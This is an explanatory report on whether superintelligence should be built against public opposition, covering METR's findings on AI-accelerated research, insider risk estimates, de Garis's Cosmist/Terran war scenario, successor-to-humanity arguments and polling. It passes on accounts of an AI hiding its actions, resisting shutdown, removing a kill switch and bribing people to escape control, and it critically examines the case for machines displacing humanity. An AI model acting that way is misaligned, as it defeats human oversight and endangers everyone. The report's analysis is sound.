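# Whether superintelligent AI should be built despite public opposition

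## What superintelligence is and what the dispute is about

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No existing system does this. Several companies are trying to build one that would. Many people, including some who work at these companies, want them to stop, or at least to wait until the public agrees. The dispute is over whether the companies should be allowed to go ahead despite this opposition.

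### What the word covers

This report defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive ...", following the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against building it. A cognitive task is any work people do with their minds, from proving a theorem to running a company. The AI has to beat the best human at nearly every such task. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

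Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be less capable than superintelligence. It would do most mental work about as well as people do. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, calls AGI the forerunner of superintelligence. One reason to expect AGI to lead to superintelligence is that a machine able to do an AI researcher's job could help design its own successor.

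Today's AI is uneven. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios that its models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", which falls short of "essentially all". Current systems also do not seem able to escape human control permanently, a judgement for which Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Scribner adds that AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it does and resisting shutdown.

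Definitions of superintelligence vary. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, defines it as any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That definition includes AGI, and a lawyer might argue that it includes some products already on sale. People who say they oppose superintelligence may therefore oppose different things.

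### Who is building it, and how far they have got

According to the Future of Life Institute, many leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among those furthest ahead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people.

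Much of the companies' effort now goes into AI that improves AI. Models write code, run experiments and help train the next models, which are better at the same work. If this loop comes to run largely without people, researchers call it recursive self-improvement.

The most detailed public evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

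These figures are uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, which much real research lacks. Outsiders also cannot fully check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, the acceleration itself is hard to doubt, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

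How soon superintelligence could follow depends mostly on whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups. As a simplified example, suppose that a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months. If the new pace holds, ten years' worth of progress takes five years. If each year's worth of progress doubles the pace again, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and the whole infinite series takes twelve months. Real research would hit some limit well before the end of the series, if only because chips take time to make.

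Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. She also reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In her view, Anthropic has already crossed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the evidence in much the same way, but he allows in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear, or that someone could stop the companies.

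None of this makes the present models superintelligent, or even very dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Legislatures and electorates take years to settle a question of this size, and the acceleration may leave them less time than that. Measurement may not help them much, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

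### What insiders say about the danger

The central technical worry is alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably pursue the aims people intend for it, even once it is too capable for them to check its work.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He was referring to future systems and said that current risks are low (Maxwell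 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already been asked for his estimate of the chance of doom at a conference in September 2025. He answered that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly* (2025). His figure and Hubinger's measure different things, because a future can go very badly without killing everyone and Amodei gave no ten-year limit.

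Such numbers are weak forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, offers a range himself but says that anyone who does so is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks catastrophe from AI is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. The security specialists Hall consulted for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argue that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. But the estimates are good evidence of what the builders believe they are doing. Someone who carries on with an activity they think has a one in ten chance of killing everybody owes the others an explanation, even if the true chance turns out to be far smaller.

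### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The text is a single sentence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions that must both hold before anyone lifts it:

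1. broad agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and
2. "strong public buy-in".

The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures on the letter, including 5,000 that came through the campaign group Ekō. The total is small compared with a national electorate, and petition signers are self-selected, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The range of signatories is more informative. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch announcement, lists the AI researchers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, the Duke and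 Duchess of Sussex, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, they are the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The letter also asked for more than one from 2023, which acknowledged a risk of extinction but did not demand a prohibition.

Under the Statement, the prohibition would stay in place until both conditions were met. Even if scientists agreed that they knew how to build a controllable superintelligence, the public would still have to support building it. The public could therefore block development even if it were wrong about safety. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the institute, gave the reason when the Statement came out: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The Statement does not specify how strong the public buy-in must be or who would measure it.

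### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about superintelligence often slide between questions that need separate answers:

- Will anyone build it?
- Would it be good if they did?
- May they build it over the objection of the people it will affect?
- Who decides?

Predicting that someone will build superintelligence does not establish that anyone may build it. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay that Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) previewed. Even if he is right that superhuman AI will arrive whatever anyone does, it does not follow that Anthropic may build it this decade, by its own methods, against the wishes of most of the people who will live with the result. A forecast about the world as a whole does not settle what a particular builder may do at a particular time, and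 people often predictably do things they have no right to do. Amodei himself does not treat the question of how and when to proceed as settled. By September he was saying "We need to slow down", as CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks* reported. A forecast can still bear on permission when someone adds a further premise, for instance that restraint by one company only hands the lead to a worse one, but that premise needs its own defence.

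Whether superintelligence would be good is also a separate question from whether its builders may impose it. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a poll that asked Americans about the futures AI companies describe as success, none of which includes a catastrophe. Most respondents disliked them. Teslo objects partly because these futures are unattractive and partly because it is unfair to force something so momentous on the rest of humanity without giving them a say. The second objection would hold even if the respondents came to enjoy the result. Some builders partly concede the point. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic who expects AI to leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable, told an interviewer that "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI."

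The dispute is also about who should decide. Coxon argued that private companies should not make this decision alone, and one can accept that without having a view on what the decision should be. There are already several proposals for who should make it. OpenAI wants the leading developers to agree on shared limits, while Sanders and Casar want Congress to legislate. In September 2026, several heads of state issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

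### Build regardless, build on conditions, never build

Some proponents hold that superintelligence should be built whatever the public thinks, either because it would be so valuable or because a rival will otherwise build it first. This report calls that position "building regardless". The heads of the big companies do not describe their own view this way, but Coxon charges that their conduct amounts to it. He said researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

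The most common position is that superintelligence should be built only if certain conditions are met, though the people who hold it agree on little else. The Statement takes this position even though it uses the word "prohibition", because the prohibition ends once the conditions hold. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". OpenAI also takes this position, at least in writing. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. They would require developers to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new level of capability, and would loosen the limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They accept that even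 a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

The two differ in who can satisfy the conditions. A company can hope to meet a safety requirement through its own research, but it cannot produce public buy-in that way, because the public may still say no even if the research is excellent.

The bill from Sanders and Casar is the clearest expression of the position that nobody should ever build superintelligence. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with prison terms of up to twenty years, and would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. He also reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, though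 not all of their reasons support a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is an argument for delay.

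## Cosmists and Terrans: de Garis's account and the case for successors to humanity

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, spent the 1990s trying to build an artificial brain while warning that more advanced versions might cause the deadliest war in history. He expected humanity to split over whether to build minds far greater than its own, and the two sides to kill each other. He still wanted the machines built, and he said more openly than most supporters of superintelligence what he would risk for it.

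De Garis was bored with computer work in industry, so he went back to university at forty and took his doctorate in Brussels. He then worked in Japan for eight years on a machine that evolved neural networks in hardware. The machine generated random circuits, tested them, kept the best, mutated them and repeated the cycle thousands of times. He later ran an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen University in China and retired in 2010, according to Danaylov's *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012).

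De Garis's prediction was public by August 1997, when Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) summarised an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*. De Garis set out the argument at length in a manuscript, *The Artilect War* (2001). He followed it with a book in 2005 and a 2008 conference paper, also titled *The Artilect War*, which condenses the argument to a few pages.

De Garis uses "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine of godlike intelligence. Cosmists want to build artilects, Terrans want to prevent it, and Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. The names are loaded, since they associate Cosmists with the cosmos and Terrans with the ground, and de Garis admits that he chose them to favour the Cosmists.

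### How capable an artilect would be

De Garis measures minds by how many bits they can process in a second. His 2008 paper gives these estimates:

- **A human brain:** 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections, each carrying about 10 bits a second, which makes 10¹⁶.
- **A hand-held artilect:** about 10²⁴ atoms, each storing one bit and switching 10¹⁵ times a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰.
- **An artilect the size of an asteroid:** 10⁵².

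The asteroid would therefore be 10³⁶ (a trillion trillion trillion) times faster than the brain. These numbers are rough. His own inputs give 10³⁹ for the hand-held figure, and the 2001 manuscript puts the asteroid at 10⁵⁵, a thousand times the later paper's figure. His estimates also depend on computers that give off almost no heat, because ordinary circuits packed that densely would explode.

Even if the figures were exact, they would measure only how often the parts of a machine change state, not how intelligent it is. A device that just flipped every bit back and forth would score 10⁴⁰ without working anything out. De Garis partly concedes this, noting that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ but nowhere near intelligent. He expects neuroscience to supply what is missing once molecular robots can explore the brain. His claim that artilects are possible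 therefore depends on a forecast about neuroscience, which the ratio of 10⁴⁰ to 10¹⁶ does not support.

De Garis makes a plainer mistake about quantum computers. He thinks a machine with N quantum bits does 2ᴺ calculations at once, and concludes that his own figures are "astronomically TOO SMALL". But reading out such a machine gives a single result, and the known speed-ups apply only to certain kinds of problem.

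None of this refutes his political argument, because a machine could be superintelligent with a tiny fraction of the 10³⁶ advantage he claims. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons. By one of his more modest calculations, a machine no cleverer than a person but running at that speed could do the work of a four-year doctorate in about thirty seconds.

### The Cosmist case

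The argument that moves de Garis most is about scale. He thinks human concerns are petty compared with what an artilect could do. People live for about eighty years on a planet circling one of 200 billion stars in one of billions of galaxies. An artilect could live indefinitely, travel among those stars and understand things no human brain can.

But size and duration are odd measures of importance. If people are insignificant because they are small, so are artilects, since even one the size of an asteroid is negligible next to a galaxy.

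De Garis has a better version of the argument, in which an alien visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything more complex. Animals, Einstein and Beethoven's Ninth never exist. Most people would call that a tragedy, even though the rise of complex life was, as he says, "no picnic for the bacteria". He asks readers to see themselves as the bacteria and to imagine what an artilect's equivalent of the Ninth might be. The story does suggest that something of great value could come after us. It works less well as a justification for human deaths, because bacteria, as far as anyone knows, lack the feelings and plans that make killing people wrong.

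De Garis also offers Cosmism as a religion for scientists. He has no patience with traditional faiths but feels the impulse behind them, and building a god that physics permits would satisfy it. He admits that he would also like to leave something behind, as the pharaohs left pyramids. These motives explain why someone might devote a career to artilects, but they are no reason for people who don't share the faith to accept a chance of dying for it.

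De Garis also appeals to human striving. He argues that curiosity is in our genes, and that once artilects are possible people will build them, much as Hillary climbed Everest. He predicts that once everyone is rich, people worldwide will grow bored, and that only a project of this size could relieve their boredom.

His last two arguments are that economic and military momentum will keep development going. Industries making household robots, teaching machines and conversational computers will employ millions of people, and their bosses will not give up their life's work to calm the public. The United States and China will each be afraid to let the other get ahead in intelligent weapons. De Garis calls these arguments "passive" because the pressures they describe will have their effect whether or not any Cosmist argues for them. They are grounds for expecting development to continue, but they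 give no one a reason to welcome it. The later section on inevitability tests that prediction.

### The Terran case, and the Cyborgs

The main Terran argument is about human survival. An artilect might come to regard people as people regard mosquitoes, and it could easily get rid of humanity if it wanted to. De Garis presents this as a risk nobody could rule out rather than a prediction, and he says the only way to bring the risk to zero is never to build an artilect.

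Zero risk is too strict a standard, because refusing to build artilects also carries risk. Pandemics and nuclear weapons would remain, and an artilect might help with both. A Terran can drop the demand for zero risk and keep most of the argument, provided the risk from artilects is large and nobody can put an upper bound on it.

De Garis's claim that artilects would be unpredictable draws on his own laboratory work. He usually did not try to find out how his evolved circuits worked, because they were too complicated and the knowledge would not have helped him design the next one. He expected that engineers would have to build artilects the same way. If so, no Cosmist could inspect an artilect's structure and calculate the odds that it would turn on people, and testing it might itself be dangerous. This part of his argument has aged well, because today's developers also end up with working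 systems whose inner workings they did not design, although they mostly train their networks by repeated small adjustments rather than by mutation and selection.

In the manuscript, de Garis answered correspondents who had suggested obvious ways to control an artilect. Some proposed installing Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. He replied that engineers could not reliably write such a rule into circuits they did not understand, and that a clever enough machine could remove it. An artilect that knew about a kill switch would have a motive to get rid of it, perhaps by bribing someone with a cure for cancer. If the artilect were spread across a network that the economy depended on, switching it off might also ruin millions of people. Keeping weapons out of its reach would fail too, because it could bargain for them. All these answers assume that the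 machine would want to survive or get its way, which de Garis does not prove. They do show why a precaution that works on simple machines may fail on a more intelligent one.

The Terrans' moral complaint is that Cosmists are selfish, because building an artilect risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who wanted no part of it. Moving the work to a distant space colony would not help, because the artilects could come back. The complaint keeps some of its force even if the danger is small, since it concerns who bears the risk and who chose it. The section on consent discusses this further.

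Other parts of the Terran case are weaker. De Garis expects many people to recoil from artilects simply because they are alien, and he compares this reaction to the instincts behind racism. The 2008 paper adds that Terrans will feel forced to kill the Cosmists before artilects become too strong to resist. Morality aside, the killing would not remove the danger, because de Garis expects new Cosmists to appear after every purge.

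Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict by having everybody become an artilect. De Garis thinks this is naive, because people would convert at different speeds and many would refuse. He also doubts that much of the person would remain. By his estimates, a speck of artilect material no bigger than a grain of sugar would have so much more computing power than the rest of the brain that the human part of the mind would be negligible. He imagines a mother who has such a grain put into her newborn's brain and finds that she has, in effect, lost the baby. This argument relies on the same raw processing rates as before, and a fast implant might not replace the person who has it. The objection about uneven conversion is more serious and doesn't depend on those rates.

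### Which side de Garis took

For about ten years, de Garis presented both the Cosmist and Terran cases and declined to choose, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking everyone else to choose. He then decided that never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy" and declared himself a Cosmist.

He was uneasy with this position. His second wife's mother died at Auschwitz, and he asks in the manuscript whether his work will make him a worse monster than the people who killed her. He describes a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants. When he asks himself whether he would go on if he were certain that billions would die, he wavers. His "cold Cosmist side" would press ahead, but the rest of him finds the idea repulsive. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, which summarises an interview posted in June 2026, reports that he is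 still torn.

De Garis says he wrote the manuscript because people should be "given the choice to stop the Cosmists" if that is what most of them want. He saw no need to halt his own research in the meantime, since he thought dangerous machines were decades off. Although de Garis, the best-known Cosmist, was willing to accept a risk of human extinction, he did not claim that Cosmists were entitled to impose that risk on an unwilling majority, though he doubted that Cosmists would wait for permission.

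### From debate to war

De Garis expects the trouble to begin at home. People buy robots and talking computers, replace them every few years with cleverer ones, and start to wonder how clever the things are going to get. Intellectuals argue about it first, then the general public. Political parties form around the question. As machines approach human ability, alarm turns to panic, and the 2008 paper predicts arson and sabotage at robot factories and the assassination of company heads. (The section on violent backlash compares this stage with the attacks of 2026.)

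In the manuscript, an incident then turns the public decisively against artilects. It might be a household robot poisoning its owners or a stock market crash caused by machines. The United Nations attempts a ban, but a few countries hold out because their economies depend on the industry, and the others may embargo them. In time, nearly every government adopts Terran policies and starts spying on suspected Cosmists.

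De Garis openly guesses at what happens after that. In his scenario, several hundred Cosmists set up a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, where they work on artilects and on weapons to deter an attack. When the Terrans find out, the two sides threaten each other with annihilation, and eventually one side acts. In the shorter 2008 version, which has no asteroid, the Terrans seize control of a world government and begin a purge, and the Cosmists, who expected it, fight back. Both versions end in what he calls "gigadeath", a war that kills billions.

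The early steps in de Garis's scenario are much more plausible than the late ones. New technologies have often provoked fear, political campaigns and sabotage. For these to escalate into a world war, a small, outlawed group would have to acquire weapons that can match those of every government on Earth. Both sides would also have to prefer mass slaughter to every compromise, including the limits on machine intelligence that de Garis expects governments to try first.

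### Testing the death toll and the dates

De Garis gets the figure of billions by plotting the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million), and extending the line to the late twenty-first century.

Suppose the line represents deaths in major wars growing at a constant rate, from 1 million in 1815 to between 50 and 100 million in 1945. Extending it implies that a major war would kill between 600 million and 1.8 billion people today, and between about 4 and 17 billion in 2090. The upper figure for 2090 is twice the number of people now alive. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The graph also omits the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people in the mid-nineteenth century and would interrupt the steady rise from Napoleon to 1914.

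Three hand-picked wars are not enough evidence for a forecast. It is still true that weapons have become far more destructive and that a war fought without restraint could kill billions. But that was already true of nuclear war, and it is not evidence of how likely people are to fight over AI.

The technical forecasts to which de Garis attached dates have a mixed record. In 1993 he announced an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In 2001 his machine could handle about 75 million, and he conceded that he still had no brain to show. He expected computers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, but commercial chips did not reach that density. He hoped for a vigorous intellectual debate on artilects before 2010. Danaylov reports that by 2012 de Garis expected the subject to be mainstream by 2014, with help from two Hollywood films. One was *Robopocalypse*, which Steven Spielberg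 planned and then shelved.

He predicted more accurately what people would want. His "talkies", conversational computers that learn their owners' interests and keep lonely people company, fairly describe present-day chatbots, and he foresaw the rivalry between the United States and China. But the chatbots arrived without atomic memory or molecular robots, and before neuroscientists had explained how the brain thinks. He was too optimistic about the hardware, and he underestimated what engineers could do without it. In 2001 he doubted that machines would reach human intelligence within fifty years, a forecast that now looks too slow.

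That error affects his prediction of war. De Garis thought decades would pass between the first signs of real machine intelligence and explosive growth, which would give the public time to organise. He says outright that if it took only a few years, there would be no debate and no artilect war, because the machines would be beyond control before the two camps had formed. If the acceleration that METR found in AI research continues, his reasoning makes the war less likely, but only because the public may lose the chance to stop the machines.

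### What the audience votes show

At the end of his lectures, de Garis asked people to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but he reports that the votes split about evenly, sometimes 60 to 40 in either direction. When he described the horrors more vividly, the results barely changed.

These votes can't substitute for a survey, because the voters had chosen to attend a lecture on artificial brains and had just listened for an hour or so to de Garis, who found artilects magnificent. He gives rough ratios without saying how many people voted, or where. He noticed that an audience with no settled opinion would split about evenly by chance, but he came to prefer the explanation that most people are, like him, divided within themselves. Members of his audiences told him afterwards that they felt this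 way.

De Garis did not expect the even split to last. His "gut feeling" was that most people would side with the Terrans once the choice became real, because fear is stronger than awe. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that an evenly divided humanity would make the war especially bitter. If most people side with the Terrans, the likelier outcome is the ban he describes, followed by a long effort to enforce it.

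### Replies from Kurzweil, Warwick and Geraci

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, argued the optimistic side against de Garis in a BBC programme called *Human V2.0*. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argues that people will merge with their machines, so there will be no separate species of machine for anyone to fight. This is the Cyborg position, and de Garis's question about the people who decline to merge applies to it. An optimist can correctly reply that refusing a technology seldom leads to war with those who adopt it, but most technologies do not threaten the people who refuse them.

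Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* gives the title of a web page announcing that de Garis, as a Cosmist, had fired the "first shot" of the artilect war in Zurich in March 2000. His target, cast as a Terran, was Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics. Warwick had warned that machines might come to dominate people, but his remedy was to upgrade people. He had surgeons put a chip in his arm in 1998 and electrodes into a nerve in 2002, so the first man de Garis cast as a Terran was literally a Cyborg. If the categories misplace so prominent a participant, they may not predict very well which side other people would take in a war.

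In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argues that writers such as Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypse, in which a perfected world replaces a flawed one and the faithful leave their mortal bodies behind. He adds that such promises bring researchers prestige and funding. De Garis would hardly deny the religious parallel, since he calls Cosmism a religion himself. He also writes that his earlier campaign for men's liberation taught him how to sell an ideology to the media. Geraci's account is a good reason to distrust these writers' confidence in their forecasts, though a prediction with religious roots can still come true.

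### The successor view today

Cosmism's central idea, that more capable minds ought to take over from humans, is older than de Garis's manuscript and now has more prominent supporters.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most influential case for successors to humanity in *Mind Children* (1988). He described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who will work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes while we fade away like aged parents. He thought little need be lost when they take over. Moravec was calmer than de Garis about the transition. According to Finney, both expected the new minds to move into space, but Moravec thought they would leave Earth alone for a while, and de Garis thought the Terrans would chase them.

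Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that a handover to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is more demanding. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly let it determine the future of life instead of humanity. He wants anyone building one to establish first what would make it worthy, and has criticised the race to build without an answer.

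Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, often appears in these lists because of other people's accounts of his views. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a late-night argument at a party in which Page defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Musk has told the story too, but he was Page's opponent in the argument and later became a business rival. It is reasonable to believe that Page said something like this, but these accounts are not enough evidence to attribute a detailed philosophy to him.

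Put together, the case has three premises:

1. Greater intelligence brings greater value into the world.
2. Our successors would have experiences worth having.
3. Preferring humans to them is mere prejudice.

These three claims are supposed to show that people should welcome their successors, even if humanity loses its place. Not everyone just named relies on all three. Faggella, for example, treats the second as a test that a machine would have to pass.

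### Does intelligence bring value?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, uses evolutionary history to dispute the first premise. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria have lasted for billions. Neither has anything like general intelligence. Humans have been around for some 300,000 years and already have the means to destroy themselves. Klotz suggests that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it, and that even a well-aligned artificial general intelligence would have the same problem.

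The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because horseshoe crabs are a whole lineage of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. Klotz also picks long-surviving lineages from among countless unintelligent ones that died out, and has only one example of general intelligence to compare them with. A Cosmist can add that what matters is creating things like symphonies, which horseshoe crabs have not done in four hundred million years, rather than lasting a long time.

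Klotz more helpfully separates kinds of value. Intelligence may help a species survive, be useful for reaching all sorts of ends, and be good in itself, but evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Successor arguments tend to infer moral worth from usefulness, for which the evidence is overwhelming. Klotz grants that science, art and moral reflection depend on general intelligence. But the same ability serves whatever its owner wants. A mind could be brilliant at covering the galaxy with identical copies of a meaningless pattern. We admire Beethoven for what he did with his gifts, and a higher processing rate does not guarantee that anyone will do something similar.

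### Would the successors have experiences worth having?

Klotz notes that a system might be highly intelligent without being conscious. If artilects felt nothing, they could spread through the galaxy making scientific discoveries that nobody enjoyed or even noticed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared such a future to a Disneyland with no children.

De Garis argues that nature assembles molecules into conscious beings every time a woman has a baby, so engineers who copy nature closely enough will eventually do it too. This supports consciousness in machines that closely resemble brains, but gives little reason to expect it in an asteroid of switching atoms, or in language models on ordinary chips, which resemble brains only loosely. A conscious machine could also be miserable. Klotz concludes that anyone who creates a new kind of conscious being has a duty to make sure it can flourish,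 but nobody yet knows how to do that for an artilect.

Some Cosmists might reply that the stakes are high enough to justify acting on a small chance of success. De Garis imagines Cosmists for whom one artilect is worth a trillion trillion people, or 10²⁴. If there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that an artilect would have a life of that value, its expected worth would still be 10¹⁵ human lives, more than a hundred thousand times the present population of the Earth. By this reasoning, it would be right to sacrifice everyone alive for a project that is almost certain to fail. But a one-in-a-billion chance of suffering on the same scale would cancel the gain. It is sensible to distrust the value assigned to an artilect, because it is made up and a number chosen this way can justify anything.

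### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

The charge of speciesism draws on the work of the philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word famous in arguing that animal suffering matters as much as comparable human suffering. De Garis once tried to persuade Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects. Singer replied that he could not decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

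Singer's principle applies to artilects. If a machine can suffer, the fact that it is made of silicon does not justify ignoring its pain, and a Terran who tortured a conscious robot for fun would be guilty of something very like racism. But people can give a being's interests fair weight without giving up the planet to it. A family may refuse to give up its home to a more talented family and still believe that the other family's interests matter.

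It also matters that people already exist and artilects do not. People alive now have plans, children and a good deal to lose. An unbuilt artilect has nothing to lose, and nobody is there to be wronged if it stays unbuilt. De Garis says that Cosmists will accuse Terrans of "deicide", the killing of gods, but nobody can kill a god that has not been made. Proponents can fairly answer that future generations do not exist yet either, and that it would still be a terrible loss if there were none. Perhaps a universe without artilects would be a similar loss. That would be a reason to hope for them some day, but a much weaker reason to let them displace the people already here.

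In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams went further and defended loyalty to humanity itself. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would go better if they managed or removed us, and he thought a person who sided with them for that reason would have misunderstood something about ethics. Not everyone accepts this, and people have used loyalty to excuse a lot of cruelty. But one can reject Williams's argument and still resist the successor view, because its supporters condemn ranking minds by species and then rank them by intelligence. Applied among humans, the same rule would let clever people push aside less clever ones, which hardly anyone who complains of speciesism would accept.

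Even if all three premises were true, they would not settle whether the people who want such minds may risk everyone else's lives to build them. Moravec's comparison to children and ageing parents does not address this, because parents grow old whether or not they have children, and a couple who have a baby do not endanger everyone else.

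## What public opposition consists of and how strong it is

De Garis polled lecture audiences by a show of hands. Pollsters have since asked representative samples of Americans related questions, almost weekly in September 2026. Most respondents are uneasy about AI and want it to develop more slowly. Somewhat smaller majorities object to superintelligence, and far fewer people have joined a campaign against it.

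"Opposition to AI" can mean any of four things:

- unease, which is expecting AI to do harm, whether to one's own job or to the whole species
- a wish to slow AI down, or to stop it for a while
- objection to superintelligence itself, whatever one thinks of today's AI
- organised action, such as joining a group, signing a petition or turning up at a planning meeting

Someone's opposition to one aspect of AI is weak evidence that they oppose another. A truck driver can dread self-driving trucks and have no opinion about superintelligence, while a programmer who uses chatbots all day may want superintelligence banned. Many people who fight a data centre would lose interest if the developer moved it to the next county.

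### Unease about AI

An Associated Press story in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), reports the concerns of Ron Theusch, who drives a truck in rural Minnesota. He says his biggest concern is losing his job to trucks that drive themselves on the interstate day and night, and he also brings up *The Terminator*. A ban on superintelligence might help prevent killer robots, but it would not stop self-driving trucks, which don't need to be superintelligent.

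Many Americans are concerned about AI's effect on work. In a CBS News/YouGov (2026) survey of 2,064 adults in mid-May, 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In March, seven in ten had said the same in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with the youngest adults the most pessimistic.

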